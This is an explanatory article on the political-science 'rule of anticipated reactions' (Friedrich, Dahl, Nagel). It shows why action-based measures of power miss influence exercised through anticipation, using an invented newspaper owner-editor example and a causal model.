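# The rule of anticipated reactions: detecting power that is exercised without observable action

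## Friedrich's rule and the kind of power it describes

The rule of anticipated reactions is an idea in political science about influence that works without any visible act. People who depend on a parliament, an employer or a voting public often predict how it would respond to a plan and change the plan before anyone objects, without any order, threat or veto. Carl Joachim Friedrich, a German-American political theorist, named the idea in 1937. He taught alternately at Harvard and Heidelberg until 1971, according to The Online Books Page. *Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"* (Turner, 2023), a mostly critical study of his career, calls the rule the one big idea that originated with him.

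Power, in this literature, is a relation between parties. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the degree to which A can make B act in ways that B "would not otherwise do". He illustrated this with two men. The first stands on a street corner and tells himself that he commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would credit him with any power over them. The second, a policeman at a junction where most cars go straight ahead, signals drivers to turn, and they turn.

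The difference between the two men lies in the word "otherwise", which introduces a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some condition had been different. The baseline is the alternative situation with which the actual one is compared. For the policeman the baseline is easy to describe, since it is the same junction and the same drivers with no signal, and anyone can watch it on another day. Dahl used "influence" interchangeably with "power", while Friedrich reserved it for the form of power in which B's conduct changes and an onlooker sees nothing that changed it.

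### The 1937 statement

Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, set out the rule in under two pages, near the end of an opening chapter on method and the nature of power. He thought political science could not define power but could only state some of its properties, one of which is that every power relation mixes consent with constraint. He placed Hitler's government towards the constraint end of a scale and the Pilgrim Fathers towards the consent end, and treated pure force and pure consent as unreal extremes. He proposed using observable signs to judge how much a government rested on each. Frequent killings, many suicides and large-scale confiscations suggested constraint, while voluntary donations, rare and light punishments and enthusiastic parades suggested consent.

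Influence is hard to classify under this scheme. Friedrich wrote that most influence changes what people do "without any outward appearance of change", and it may involve a lot of constraint even when only consent is visible. An observer using his list of signs would therefore mistake much constraint for consent. Friedrich compared the influence of parliament or public opinion on a government with the influence of a courtesan on a king, which is equally hard to identify. His explanation was that the person under influence anticipates the reactions of whoever exercises it.

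Friedrich's main evidence is an anecdote. Somebody once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior permanent official at the British Foreign Office, how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy. Crowe answered that he knew of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had obliged the Foreign Office to change its policy, implying that public opinion counted for very little. Friedrich thought that Crowe had overlooked the almost daily discussions in which policymakers at the Foreign Office predicted how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves. Because their predictions were usually correct, they stayed out of trouble and seldom had to reverse course, so Crowe had counted only the occasions when they predicted wrongly.

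The second example is much graver. Before the First World War, Britain did not make clear whether it would fight in a European war, and the French statesman Raymond Poincaré was among those who later named this hesitancy as a major cause of the war. Friedrich attributed it to the Foreign Secretary, Lord Grey, and his fear of the Liberal public. Grey believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to join France and Russia against Germany. The cabinet therefore made no such announcement, and the Liberal public had no occasion to bring it down. Friedrich called this influence "of the most fatal sort". Crowe lived through this case and bitterly opposed the policy, yet the only case of public influence he could remember was a different one.

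The argument about Grey depends on two counterfactuals. The first is that the cabinet would have fallen if it had declared its position. Friedrich supported this by citing "considered opinion", by which he apparently meant the general judgement of informed people in the 1930s. The second is that Grey would have spoken out if he had not feared the Liberals. Only the second makes his silence a case of influence, and Friedrich more or less took it for granted. A foreign secretary may keep quiet for other reasons, such as doubts about the policy or a wish to avoid committing himself in negotiations. Friedrich's examples illustrate well how influence could work in this way, but they are weak evidence that it did.

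### An inference from visible reversals

Friedrich formulated the rule as an inference an observer can draw, not as a description of a mechanism. If we see an earlier decision reversed in some political setting and can trace the reversal to a particular person or group, then the whole setting, Friedrich wrote, "is likely to be permeated by the influence" of that person or group.

Crowe took a single reversal in a career as a measure of how little the public mattered, but for Friedrich the same case showed that the public could force a retreat and sometimes would. Officials who know this have good reason to consider the public's likely reaction on other questions, including the many on which they never retreat. On this reading, the Venezuela affair is one instance of a widespread influence, and it became visible because the Foreign Office misjudged the public's reaction.

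Friedrich claimed only that pervasive influence is "likely", and the inference runs in one direction. He gave no way of telling which decisions the influence shaped, or by how much. Nor does a clean record support the opposite conclusion. If B forecasts perfectly, B never has to retreat, and a setting full of influence will contain no reversals from which to infer it. (How far reversals can carry the weight of evidence is a question for research design, and Friedrich did not pursue it.)

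Later writers have mostly used the name for the explanation rather than for this inference. Turner, for instance, describes the rule as the influenced person adjusting their actions to the other party's anticipated reactions. The rule now usually means that influence often works this way.

Formal rank is a poor guide to who adjusts to whom, because superiors also anticipate the reactions of people below them. In Friedrich's own cases, a foreign secretary, his senior officials and a king anticipate the reactions of members of parliament, newspaper readers and a mistress who holds no office. Turner notes that the concept applies to officeholders, subordinates and citizens alike.

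Friedrich extended the idea to subordinates. In a later definition that Turner quotes, officials use discretion properly when they follow a superior's instructions or anticipated reactions, as well as the technical requirements of the job. Friedrich wanted a civil service with wide discretion, and he thought parliaments and courts were weak instruments for controlling it. An official who keeps asking how his superiors would react is under some control even when nobody supervises him. That conclusion supported Friedrich's case for wide discretion, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want better evidence than anecdotes. He returned to the subject in *Man and His Government* (1963), in a seventeen-page chapter called "Influence and the Rule of Anticipated Reactions".

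### The mechanism in four steps

Stripped of its historical detail, the process that Friedrich described goes like this:

1. A has a wish about what B does, and some capacity to react if B does something else.
2. B forms an expectation of how A would react to the courses open to B.
3. B adjusts, choosing a different course from the one B would have taken without that expectation.
4. A sees nothing to object to and has no reason to act.

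In Grey's case, A is the Liberal public and its representatives in Parliament, who wanted no commitment to a continental war and could deprive the cabinet of its majority. Grey expected them to do so if he declared for France and Russia, so he kept the British position vague, and they left the cabinet in place. A historian searching the parliamentary record would find no moment when the Liberals imposed their will on the Foreign Secretary, because Grey's adjustment had given them no reason to. In the third step, B engages in advance compliance, which means doing what one expects another party to want before that party has acted. When the other party is a ruler or a superior, some writers call this anticipatory obedience.

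The reaction that B foresees can also be a reward. Dahl returned to the subject in an encyclopedia article, *Power* (1968), with the example of an American senator who regularly votes as he thinks the president would like. The president has not asked him to, or taken any other action towards him. The senator thinks that if he loses the next election, a grateful president might make him a federal judge.

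Dahl used the example of the senator to show how odd causation is in such cases. The judgeship cannot have caused the votes, because it would come after them, and no earlier act by this president explains them either. The immediate cause is the senator's expectation, which may come from a general belief that people return favours, or from political lore about how presidents treat loyal senators. The senator may have formed it over the years without the current president doing anything to encourage it. To explain the expectation, an investigator therefore has to look beyond the dealings between the president and the senator, at whatever taught the senator what to expect.

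### Orders, threats and habits

Three more familiar things resemble advance compliance from the outside, since in each of them B ends up doing what suits A.

To give an order, A must already have decided something. Herbert Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets somebody else's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. Dahl's drivers accept the policeman's authority in this sense. They do not need to work out what he wants, because he shows them. Someone who complies in advance has no decision of A's to follow. Grey had received no instruction from the Liberal public, so he had to work out for himself what it would decide, and the choice he then made was formally his own. A subordinate who complies in advance therefore cannot justify his action by pointing to an order, as an obedient one can, but only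 by pointing to his own guess.

A stated threat is closer, because it too works through B's expectations. Dahl imagined a student called Jones who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor doesn't change the chance, but when the professor tells Jones that he will fail the course unless he reads the book, it rises to about 99 in a hundred. Jones reads the book because of what he expects to happen, just as Grey kept quiet because of what he expected. The difference is that the professor created Jones's expectation, on a particular day and in words that a witness could repeat. If Jones had instead read the book because older students told him that this professor fails people who skip it, the result would have been the same without the professor saying anything.

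The line between these two cases is not sharp. This year's students may, for example, remember a threat the professor made to last year's class. Dahl allowed for such indirect control, in which A at some point changes B's surroundings and B keeps responding without further effort from A. For most purposes, B counts as anticipating if A did not communicate a threat to B about the conduct in question.

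Habit differs in another way, because someone acting from habit consults no expectation about A, so the second step is missing. The drivers who kept to the right while the man on the corner silently commanded them to were doing what they always do, and they would have done the same if he had silently commanded them to keep to the left. But a habit can begin as compliance. An official may at first avoid a subject because he fears a minister's reaction, and twenty years later avoid it because the office has never dealt with it. By then his conduct looks the same as before, and he may sincerely say that no minister entered his mind. Whether he is still complying depends on whether he would take up the subject if he learned that ministers had come to welcome it.

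### Having power without exercising it

Dahl stated a puzzle about the senator's case and only partly solved it. Suppose the senator has judged the president correctly and gets his judgeship. His loyal voting has led the president to do something he would not otherwise have done, so by the ordinary definition the senator has power over the president. In Dahl's older version of the same relation, the courtier who pleases his king and receives a duchy controls the king.

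Dahl separated having power from exercising it. The courtier exercises power over the king, but the king has power because he can confer a dukedom, and this gains him the courtier's willing compliance without his having to act. Friedrich was interested in this second kind of power. It also fits an older definition by the sociologist Max Weber, which Dahl quoted, of power as the probability that an actor will be in a position to carry out his own will despite resistance. An actor can be in that position even if nobody actually resists.

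Dahl suggested intention as one way to distinguish exercising power from merely having it. A exercises power when A makes known an intention to act in some way that depends on what B does. A merely has power when B attributes such an intention to A and behaves accordingly. Dahl recognized that a researcher studying unexercised power would then, in principle, need to look only at B's perceptions, and might find as many power structures in a country as there are people with different guesses about one another's intentions.

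The first of the four steps blocks that result because it is a condition on A that holds or fails regardless of what B believes. The House of Commons really could bring down a cabinet, so Grey feared something that could happen. A minister who softens a bill to placate a committee that has no view of the bill and no means of stopping it also changes his conduct, but he does so because of a false belief about the committee.

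## Why counting actions and sanctions gives the wrong answer

Besides defining power, Dahl proposed a way to measure it in his 1957 article, by comparing what B does when A acts with what B does when A does not. This is an action-based measure. In his encyclopedia article *Power*, Dahl placed it in a larger family of measures that gauge A's power by the change A causes in B, and he noted that scholars had proposed measures of this type more often than any other. They work well for the policeman at the junction, but when B complies in advance, they can even make the more feared of two people appear less powerful.

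### Dahl's measure and its two conditions

Take one act by A, called w, and one response by B, called x. Dahl's measure is M, from *Macht*, the German word for power:

M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the probability that B does x if A does w, and p2 is the probability that B does x if A does not do w. In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for this on national television and 0.1 if he does not, so M, which is p1 − p2, is 0.3. For the professor's threat to Jones, M is 0.98.

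M can be as low as −1, as in Dahl's example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn, but who would have stayed home if his father had said nothing. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker 1964) points out that A can still use this negative power by ordering the opposite of what A wants. When M is zero, B is equally likely to respond whether or not A acts, and Dahl took this to mean that no power relation exists.

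Dahl attached two conditions to the claim that A has power over B, and called them obvious but important in research. The first is that A's attempt must come before B's response. In his example, a company's president announces new policies and his top officials comply immediately. Investigation then shows that the head of the sales department had suggested every policy to him first, which changes the answer to who runs the company. The second condition is that A and B must have some connection, because there is no "action at a distance". Dahl left "connection" undefined, but the condition had a practical use because it let a researcher discard many supposed power relations early.

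Both conditions are reasonable for orders and threats, but anticipation complicates each. Suppose the head of sales proposes only policies that he expects the president to want. He still speaks first and the president still follows, so the order of events suggests that the sales department is shaping policy, when in fact the president's wishes are. A researcher who looks for a connection between a president and a hopeful senator, such as meetings, letters or telephone calls, may find none, and on Dahl's advice would then "proceed no further".

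### An invented newspaper

The next example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but its setting is familiar in sociology. Breed's *Social Control in the Newsroom* treats the newspaper publisher as a case of the general problem leaders have in getting people at lower levels to follow their policies.

An editor has 100 stories that are critical of the paper's owner. Twenty are weak, and she would drop them whoever owned the paper. The other 80 are worth publishing, and their values to her are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The owner sometimes punishes her after a critical story appears, and each punishment does her 1.25 units of harm on the same scale. She therefore runs a story only if its value is greater than 1.25 times the chance of punishment, which she estimates correctly.

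Suppose she expects a 0.75 chance of punishment for running a story. The expected penalty is then 0.9375, and 75 of the 80 good stories are worth less than that. She drops those 75 and the 20 weak ones, 95 in all, and runs the other 5, of which the owner punishes 3.75 on average.

Under a milder owner, she expects a 0.25 chance of punishment for each story she runs. Her expected loss per story falls to 0.3125, and only 25 of the good stories are worth less than that. She drops 45 stories and runs 55, and the owner punishes her for an average of 13.75 of them.

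To calculate M, let w be an open objection by the owner before a story appears, and let x be the editor's decision to drop it. An open objection makes punishment certain, so the editor expects to lose the full 1.25, which is more than any story is worth. She therefore drops every story that either owner objects to, and p1 is 1 for both owners. Without an objection, she drops 95 in 100 stories under the feared owner and 45 in 100 under the milder one. M is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for the feared owner and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the milder one.

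By this measure the milder owner is eleven times as powerful. He also has more visible sanctions (punishments, vetoes or reversals that A carries out and an observer can record), with 13.75 against 3.75. But an editor with nothing to fear would have dropped only the 20 weak stories. Fear removed 75 stories from the paper under the first owner and 25 under the second, so both measures rank the owners in the wrong order.

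The pattern is easier to see with more owners. If q is the chance of punishment that the editor expects, the editor drops 100q stories out of fear, for any q up to 0.8. M is 0.8 − q, and the average number of punishments is q × (80 − 100q).

| Chance of punishment (q) | Stories dropped without an objection | Stories run | Average punishments | Stories removed by fear | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
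| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 75 | 3.75 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 55 | 13.75 | 25 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 95 | 5 | 3.75 | 75 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Punishments rise with fear at first, because the owner punishes a larger share of the stories that appear. Once the chance of punishment passes 0.4, they fall, because so few stories appear. An owner who punishes one critical story in twenty and an owner who punishes three in four both hand out 3.75 punishments on average, although fear keeps 5 stories out of the paper under the first and 75 under the second. A legislature that can call an agency to hostile hearings may likewise hold few of them because it seldom minds what the agency does, or because the agency takes great care not to provoke one. A researcher cannot correct for this by treating fewer punishments as a sign of more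 influence, since punishments rise with influence over half of the range and fall as it grows over the rest.

M falls steadily as fear rises in the table, but a low M is a sign of hidden influence there only because every owner can stop any story by objecting. Elsewhere, it can mean that the owner has little influence. An owner about to sell the paper might be feared by nobody and able to persuade the editor to drop only 5 stories beyond the weak ones. His p1 would be 0.25 and his p2 would be 0.20, so M would be 0.05, the same as for the feared owner. Reporting p1 and p2 separately would distinguish these two men, but it would not distinguish the feared owner from one whose editor happened to have 95 weak stories.

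### Where the influence goes missing

The bottom row of the table is the extreme case. The editor drops everything, so the owner has no occasion to object or to punish. A researcher could not even estimate p1 from the paper's records, because they would contain no case in which the owner acted. If the researcher somehow learned that an objection would have changed nothing, M would be zero. On Dahl's reading, there would then be no power relation between the owner and the editor, even though the editor had suppressed 80 good stories for fear of the owner.

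When B complies in advance, A may have done nothing that a witness could report or an archive could record. A secret phone call from the owner to the editor is different because it is an act, and a candid witness or a better archive would allow it to be counted.

Measures that count who wins formal decisions have the same gap. In *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl judged people most influential if they successfully initiated policy proposals in these areas. This count misses any proposal that someone withheld because they expected it to provoke anger. More generally, it misses nondecisions, which are issues that never reach a formal decision because someone keeps them off the agenda or is deterred from raising them.

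The feared owner at 0.75 presents a different problem. Suppose he does object now and then, a researcher records every objection, and the resulting M of 0.05 is accurate. It measures what an open objection would add, which is 5 stories in 100. But it is a poor measure of the owner's influence on the paper, because the baseline is a year in which he says nothing and the editor is still afraid of him. The comparison therefore treats the 75 stories that fear has already removed as ones she would have dropped anyway.

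Riker's discussion of causes helps explain this. He argued that definitions like Dahl's depend on the everyday idea of a cause as a recipe, which he took from the philosopher Douglas Gasking. To say that heat causes iron to glow is to say that you can make iron glow by heating it. Riker objected that a recipe treats everything except the manipulated factor as fixed. When people say that a monopolist raised the price by restricting supply, for example, they take demand as given, although it may also have changed and affected the price. In the newspaper case, M varies the owner's objection but treats the editor's expectation of punishment as fixed, even though that expectation accounts for most of the missing stories.

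Riker preferred definitions of power that reflect all the necessary and sufficient conditions for an outcome. This approach is promising for the newspaper case, because a full account of why the editor dropped a good story must include what she expected the owner to do. But Riker did not supply a general measure. The existing definition he thought came closest, by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, covers only committees and similar bodies that decide by voting.

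### The chameleon in the Senate

Action-based measures can also credit influence to the person who anticipates others' reactions. Dahl found this problem in his own research. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 American senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 by their influence over Senate decisions on foreign policy and on taxes and the economy.

In principle, a senator can work for a bill, work against it or do nothing. His influence when he works for bills is the chance that the Senate passes a bill he works for, minus the chance that it passes a bill when he does nothing. His influence when he works against them is the chance of passage when he does nothing, minus the chance when he works against. If the two are added together, the cases in which he does nothing cancel out:

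(p_for − p_nothing) + (p_nothing − p_against) = p_for − p_against

This was convenient, because nobody kept a systematic record of what senators did before a vote. The researchers used each senator's recorded vote, which was always either for or against, as a sign of how he had acted beforehand. Their final ranking used a more elaborate comparison of senators in pairs, but Dahl noted that it had the same weakness.

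Dahl called this weakness the problem of the chameleon. Suppose a senator takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. If he always guesses correctly, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and defeats every bill he votes against. His score, the pass rate of bills he supports minus the pass rate of bills he opposes, is 1 − 0 = 1. This is the highest possible score, and it puts him above a colleague who campaigns hard for his bills and sometimes loses. Yet he has influenced nobody. Dahl wrote that, by common sense, the Senate has power over this senator.

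A special case is the satellite, who follows one powerful colleague. Senators George and Hoey both ranked in the top group in both policy areas. Dahl supposed that Hoey never took a position of his own and always followed George, though he said he had no evidence for this. Hoey would then have ranked as high as George without influencing him or any other senator.

Dahl's remedy was to observe what senators do before the vote. If a senator only guessed the outcome and went along with it, the researcher should treat him as having done nothing, and should estimate his influence from the bills he actually worked for or against. Dahl thought this easily solved the conceptual problem, but a practical one remained, because such observations are very hard to collect even for the Senate, whose business is unusually visible and well recorded. If they did not exist for the Senate, he doubted that they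 would exist for other institutions.

The remedy removes the power wrongly credited to the chameleon, but it does not credit any to the majority whose vote he was trying to predict. The other senators may have done nothing to him beforehand, which leaves no act of theirs for M to measure. So even after the correction, M does not capture Dahl's common-sense verdict that the Senate has power over the senator.

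A tally of decisions would make the editor look like the dominant figure at the newspaper, because she made all 95 decisions to drop a story. Closer observation could reinforce that mistaken impression, since a researcher who sat beside her all year would see her make every decision alone, without a word from the owner.

### Dahl's defence of the formal concept

Dahl expected readers to object that his measure, M, was unusable, and he ended the article with a dialogue about this between a conceptual theorist and a strict operationalist, who thinks a concept means no more than the procedure used to measure it. The operationalist says that the data M requires will hardly ever exist and that every researcher will have to improvise. He suggests it would be more honest to drop the single word "power" and talk about Power 1, Power 2 and so on, with one label for each procedure.

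The theorist concedes most of this but replies that the observations are difficult, not impossible, and that the formal concept provides "a standard against which to compare the operational alternatives we actually employ". Researchers may have to use defective measures, but they will at least know how those measures are defective, which may help them invent better ones.

The defence works for the chameleon. His roll-call score for influence is the highest possible, but the formal concept requires evidence that his activity changed a bill's chance of passing, and there is none. Votes are a poor stand-in because they don't show whether he changed that chance, so a better measure would need observations of what happened to a bill's prospects when he acted. Baldwin defends Dahl's New Haven study in a similar way. He argues that its critics attacked its working measures, mainly one of the six,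 and hardly disputed the abstract concept of power.

The defence does not apply to the newspaper example, which gives exact values for p1 and p2 and so leaves no gap between the concept and the data. M itself ranks the owners in the wrong order, so checking other measures against M cannot reveal the same error in them.

Dahl's verbal definition handles this case better than his formula, M. The definition depends only on what B would "otherwise" do, and in a natural sense the editor would not otherwise have dropped those 75 stories. Riker called M a straightforward formalization of Dahl's intuitive idea, but M is narrower than that idea because it defines "otherwise" as "if A does not perform this act".

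A defender of M could reply that Dahl left the choice of act to the researcher, who could take w to be the owner's whole practice of punishing critical stories and compare it with never punishing any. The feared owner then scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 and the milder one 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, which ranks them correctly. This reply is fair when the owner has such a practice and the editor has learned from it. It helps less when her expectation comes from gossip about owners in general, like the political lore behind the senator's hope of a judgeship, because this owner may have no such practice to measure.

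Another approach ignores A's acts. *Power* describes a proposal by the economist John Harsanyi to measure the strength of A's power by how much B would lose by refusing. For the editor, this is her expected loss from running a story, which is 0.9375 under the feared owner and 0.3125 under the milder one. This measure also ranks the two owners correctly, but a researcher would have to find out what the editor expects, which is not in any record of what the owner did.

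Dahl later changed the definition in response to a book by his former student Jack Nagel. In the 1976 edition of his textbook *Modern Political Analysis*, A's preferences, rather than A's actions, lead to a change in B's behaviour. Baldwin regards this as the one fundamental revision among the many small ones Dahl made, and reports that Dahl chose the new wording because it made it easier to take account of Friedrich's rule.

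## Deciding what to vary: wishes, capacity or expectations

A counterfactual comparison requires an investigator to choose which condition differs between the actual situation and the baseline. Dahl's M varies A's action, so it misses the influence A already has on B before acting. To detect that influence, the investigator has to vary something else that affects B's conduct. Friedrich's mechanism offers three candidates: what A wants, what A can do about it, and what B expects.

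### Nagel's case against Dahl's conditions

Jack Nagel had criticized Dahl before publishing the book that led Dahl to revise his definition. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) argued that two of Dahl's necessary conditions for a power relation exclude influence that works through anticipated reactions. These conditions are a positive action by the power holder and a demonstrable connection between the two parties. The case of the senator who hopes for a judgeship may meet neither condition.

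Nagel thought the same conditions exclude influence through manipulating information. Suppose a false rumour spreads through the newsroom that the owner once had an editor dismissed. The owner could easily deny it but keeps quiet because the rumour suits him. His silence may keep stories out of the paper, even though he has taken no positive action.

Nagel's 1968 remedy modified Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's concept to allow directly for both forms of influence. In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), he redefined power as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Under this definition, A no longer has to do anything. There must still be a route by which A's preference causes the outcome, but it may run entirely through B's beliefs.

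The investigator must also specify the outcome. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, quotes Nagel's argument that if power is a kind of causation, "X has power" is incomplete until someone says over what outcome, just as "X causes" is incomplete until someone says what X causes. For the newspaper, the claim to test is that the owner's wish to keep critical stories out affects how many of them the editor drops. This method cannot test whether the owner is powerful in general.

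The political theorist Brian Barry proposed varying the preferences of the other people involved. As *power and luck* (2012) explains, Barry called an actor decisive to the extent that trying raises his chance of getting what he wants. An actor has more power if he is decisive against a wider range of opposing preferences. This sensibly distinguishes a strong actor from one whom nobody happens to oppose, but it still depends on what happens when the actor tries. If trying means objecting to a story, the feared owner's decisiveness is 0.05, the same as M. Barry would call the owner's 0.95 chance of getting his way without trying "luck".

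### Expectations and the order of events

When B acts in anticipation, B is responding to an expectation already held, so the cause still comes before the effect. The order only seems reversed, as when the senator votes for the sake of a judgeship that he has not yet received. Herbert Simon discussed this problem in a 1953 article on observing and measuring political power. When people act on expectations, an investigator who records only what they do, and in what order, cannot tell who is influencing whom, and has to observe the expectations as well.

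Nagel gave expectations a central place for the same reason. According to *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power* (Samuel and Zelditch, 1986), he adopted the theory of subjective expected utility to explain Friedrich's rule. In this theory, B multiplies the value of each possible outcome of a choice by the probability B assigns to it, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Because the probabilities are B's own, B's compliance depends on how B expects A to use power, which may differ from how A actually uses it. The newspaper editor chooses this way when she weighs a story's value against the penalty she expects.

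Samuel and Zelditch object that B's expectations include not only a probability of punishment but also a view of what A wants and what A would threaten or promise. They list four sources for such expectations: B's own dealings with A, a report from a third party, experience of people like A, and traditions about such people that B has absorbed. An editor may have concluded from three earlier jobs that owners dislike criticism. If her current owner changes his mind, she will keep dropping stories unless she hears about it, because her expectation was never based on him. A counterfactual about his wishes therefore has to specify whether she learns of the change.

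### A causal model of the newspaper

A structural causal model makes these alternatives precise. It consists of a set of variables and equations that say how each one depends on others. Six variables are enough for the newspaper:

- W is 1 if the owner wants critical stories kept out and 0 if he is indifferent.
- K is 1 if he is able to punish the editor and 0 if he is not.
- Q is the actual chance that he punishes her for a story she runs: Q = 0.75 × W × K.
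- E is the chance of punishment that she expects. If she is well informed, E = Q.
- D is the number of stories she drops: D = 20 + 100 × E, for any E up to 0.8.
- P is the average number of punishments: P = Q × (100 − D).

The owner's wish (W) and capacity (K) shape the editor's expectation, which determines her choice (D). His reaction (P) depends on her choice and also directly on his wish and capacity. No equation makes D depend on P, so no cause in the model comes after its effect. With W and K both at 1, the equations give the feared owner's figures of 95 dropped stories and 3.75 punishments.

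The investigator computes a counterfactual by intervening on the model. An intervention, as Muskalla defines it, sets one variable to a chosen value, regardless of what that variable's own equation would give, and leaves the variables that variable depends on unchanged. The other equations then give the consequences.

Changing A's wish means setting W to 0, so that the owner no longer minds criticism. If the editor knows this, E falls to 0 and she drops only the 20 weak stories. If the owner changes his mind secretly, E stays at 0.75 and she keeps dropping 95 until she finds out.

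Removing A's capacity means setting K to 0. The owner dislikes the stories as much as before but can no longer punish the editor, for instance because a new contract prevents it. Here too, she drops 20 stories if she knows about the change and 95 if she does not.

To vary B's expectation, the researcher sets E directly and leaves the owner's wishes and capacity unchanged. Suppose a colleague wrongly assures the editor that the owner has mellowed, and she now expects a 0.25 chance of punishment. She drops 45 stories and runs 55.

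| Situation | Chance she expects | Stories dropped | Stories run | Average punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared owner, unchanged | 0.75 | 95 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Owner indifferent, editor knows | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Owner indifferent, editor does not know | 0.75 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Owner unable to punish, editor knows | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Owner unable to punish, editor does not know | 0.75 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
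| Owner unchanged, editor expects less | 0.25 | 45 | 55 | 41.25 |

The editor drops 45 stories both in the last row and under the milder owner, but the number of punishments differs. The milder owner punishes her for a quarter of the 55 stories she runs, or 13.75 on average. The feared owner, still as harsh as ever, punishes her for three-quarters of them, or 41.25. A researcher counting punishments would see them rise elevenfold in the year the editor became less afraid.

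### What the three comparisons measure

Varying the wish shows how far the outcome depends on what A wants. A wish-based measure compares outcomes under different wishes of A, whether or not A acts, and Nagel's 1975 definition requires this kind of measure. For the feared owner and a well-informed editor, it gives 95 − 20 = 75 stories, and for the milder owner it gives 45 − 20 = 25, so it ranks the two owners correctly.

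A wish can also lead to orders and objections, and a wish-based measure includes their effects. Suppose the feared owner objects in advance to each of the 5 stories that the editor still means to run, and she drops those too. His wish then accounts for the loss of all 80 good stories, 75 through anticipation and 5 through open objection. If the milder owner did the same, his wish would also account for the loss of all 80, but 25 through anticipation and 55 through open objection. To isolate the effect of anticipation, the investigator has to vary the wish while holding A's open objections fixed, in this example at zero.

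The result also depends on which other wish the investigator chooses. Indifference is the natural choice for finding out how many stories the editor drops out of fear. But suppose the owner wanted criticism and punished her just as readily for leaving it out. Dropping a story would then bring her an average penalty of 0.9375, so she would run all 80 good stories and any weak one she minded printing by less than that. If all 20 weak stories met this condition, the number dropped would fall from 95 to 0. That difference of 95 measures how far the owner could move the paper by wanting something else. The effect of his present wish is the difference of 75 found with indifference.

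Removing capacity shows how much of B's conduct depends on A's ability to react. In the table, it produces the same result as changing the wish, because the owner punishes only if he both wants to and can. Both comparisons identify the same 75 stories, so adding the two results would count each of them twice.

Varying A's wish and varying A's capacity give different results when B cares about A's wish for its own sake. Suppose the editor is fond of the owner and, even with nothing to fear, would drop any story worth less than 0.1 to her if she knew that he disliked it. That covers 8 of the 80 good stories. She already drops those 8 out of fear, so she still drops 95 stories in total when she fears him. If he openly loses the ability to punish her, she drops 28, and if he openly becomes indifferent, she drops 20. His wish therefore accounts for 75 of the 95 dropped stories, and his capacity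 for 67.

A's capacity influences B only if B believes in it. Gilabert observes in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* that a threat to kill or imprison somebody can dissuade them only if they are convinced that the other party can carry it out. This conviction can persist after the capacity is gone, so an owner who has secretly lost the right to dismiss staff still influences the editor as long as she thinks he has it.

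Varying the expectation shows how sensitive B's conduct is to B's beliefs about A, but by itself it cannot show that A has power. If the owner has secretly become indifferent, lowering E from 0.75 to 0 would still bring back 75 stories, although changing his present wish would bring back none. Fear of a wish he no longer has is keeping the stories out. The expectation may even have been mistaken from the start, as with the minister who softens a bill to placate a committee that has no view of it.

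Much of this disagreement comes from timing. The secretly indifferent owner's present wishes do not affect the newspaper, but the wishes he held last year do, because the editor formed her expectations then. Investigators may therefore get different answers, both of which can be correct, depending on whether they suppose that he became indifferent this morning or five years ago.

How quickly the editor discovers the change depends partly on how many critical stories she still prints. If punishments were independent, her chance of escaping punishment for all 5 of her critical stories under the old regime was 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand, so she should soon suspect that something has changed. An editor who expects a 0.8 chance of punishment runs no critical stories, so she will never discover the change from her own experience.

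All three comparisons can miss influence when more than one source is sufficient to produce the same effect. Suppose a large advertiser also hates the 75 stories that the editor drops for fear of the owner. He would withdraw his account if she ran any of them, and she would rather drop a story than lose the account. If only one of the two men becomes indifferent, she still drops all 75 because of the other, but if both do, the number of dropped stories falls from 95 to 20.

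The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of causes for cases of this sort. In one of their examples, two fires are spreading towards a house, and the first to arrive destroys it. Had nobody started that fire, the other would have burned the house down anyway. Halpern and Pearl therefore test whether the outcome depends on a suspected cause under some contingency, which is a further change to the facts, such as removing the other fire. They allow only contingencies that do not interfere with causal processes already under way, since otherwise the fire that arrived too late would also count as a cause. At the newspaper, neither fear takes effect before the other, so a researcher can reasonably test the owner's wish by supposing that the advertiser does not care, and vice versa. Each wish then accounts for the same 75 stories.

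### A wish is not an exercise of power

One objection to wish-based measures is that wanting something is not doing anything. In his 1957 article, Dahl distinguished the base of A's power, resources such as a president's veto or patronage, from the means of using it, such as threats and promises. He called the base "inert, passive" and wrote that A must exploit it somehow to change what others do. Balzer (1992), in *A Theory of Power in Small Groups*, likewise characterizes the exertion of power by the actors' intentions and a causal connection they believe in. On either account, an owner who merely dislikes criticism has exerted no power over anyone, so it may seem odd to measure his power by changing what he likes.

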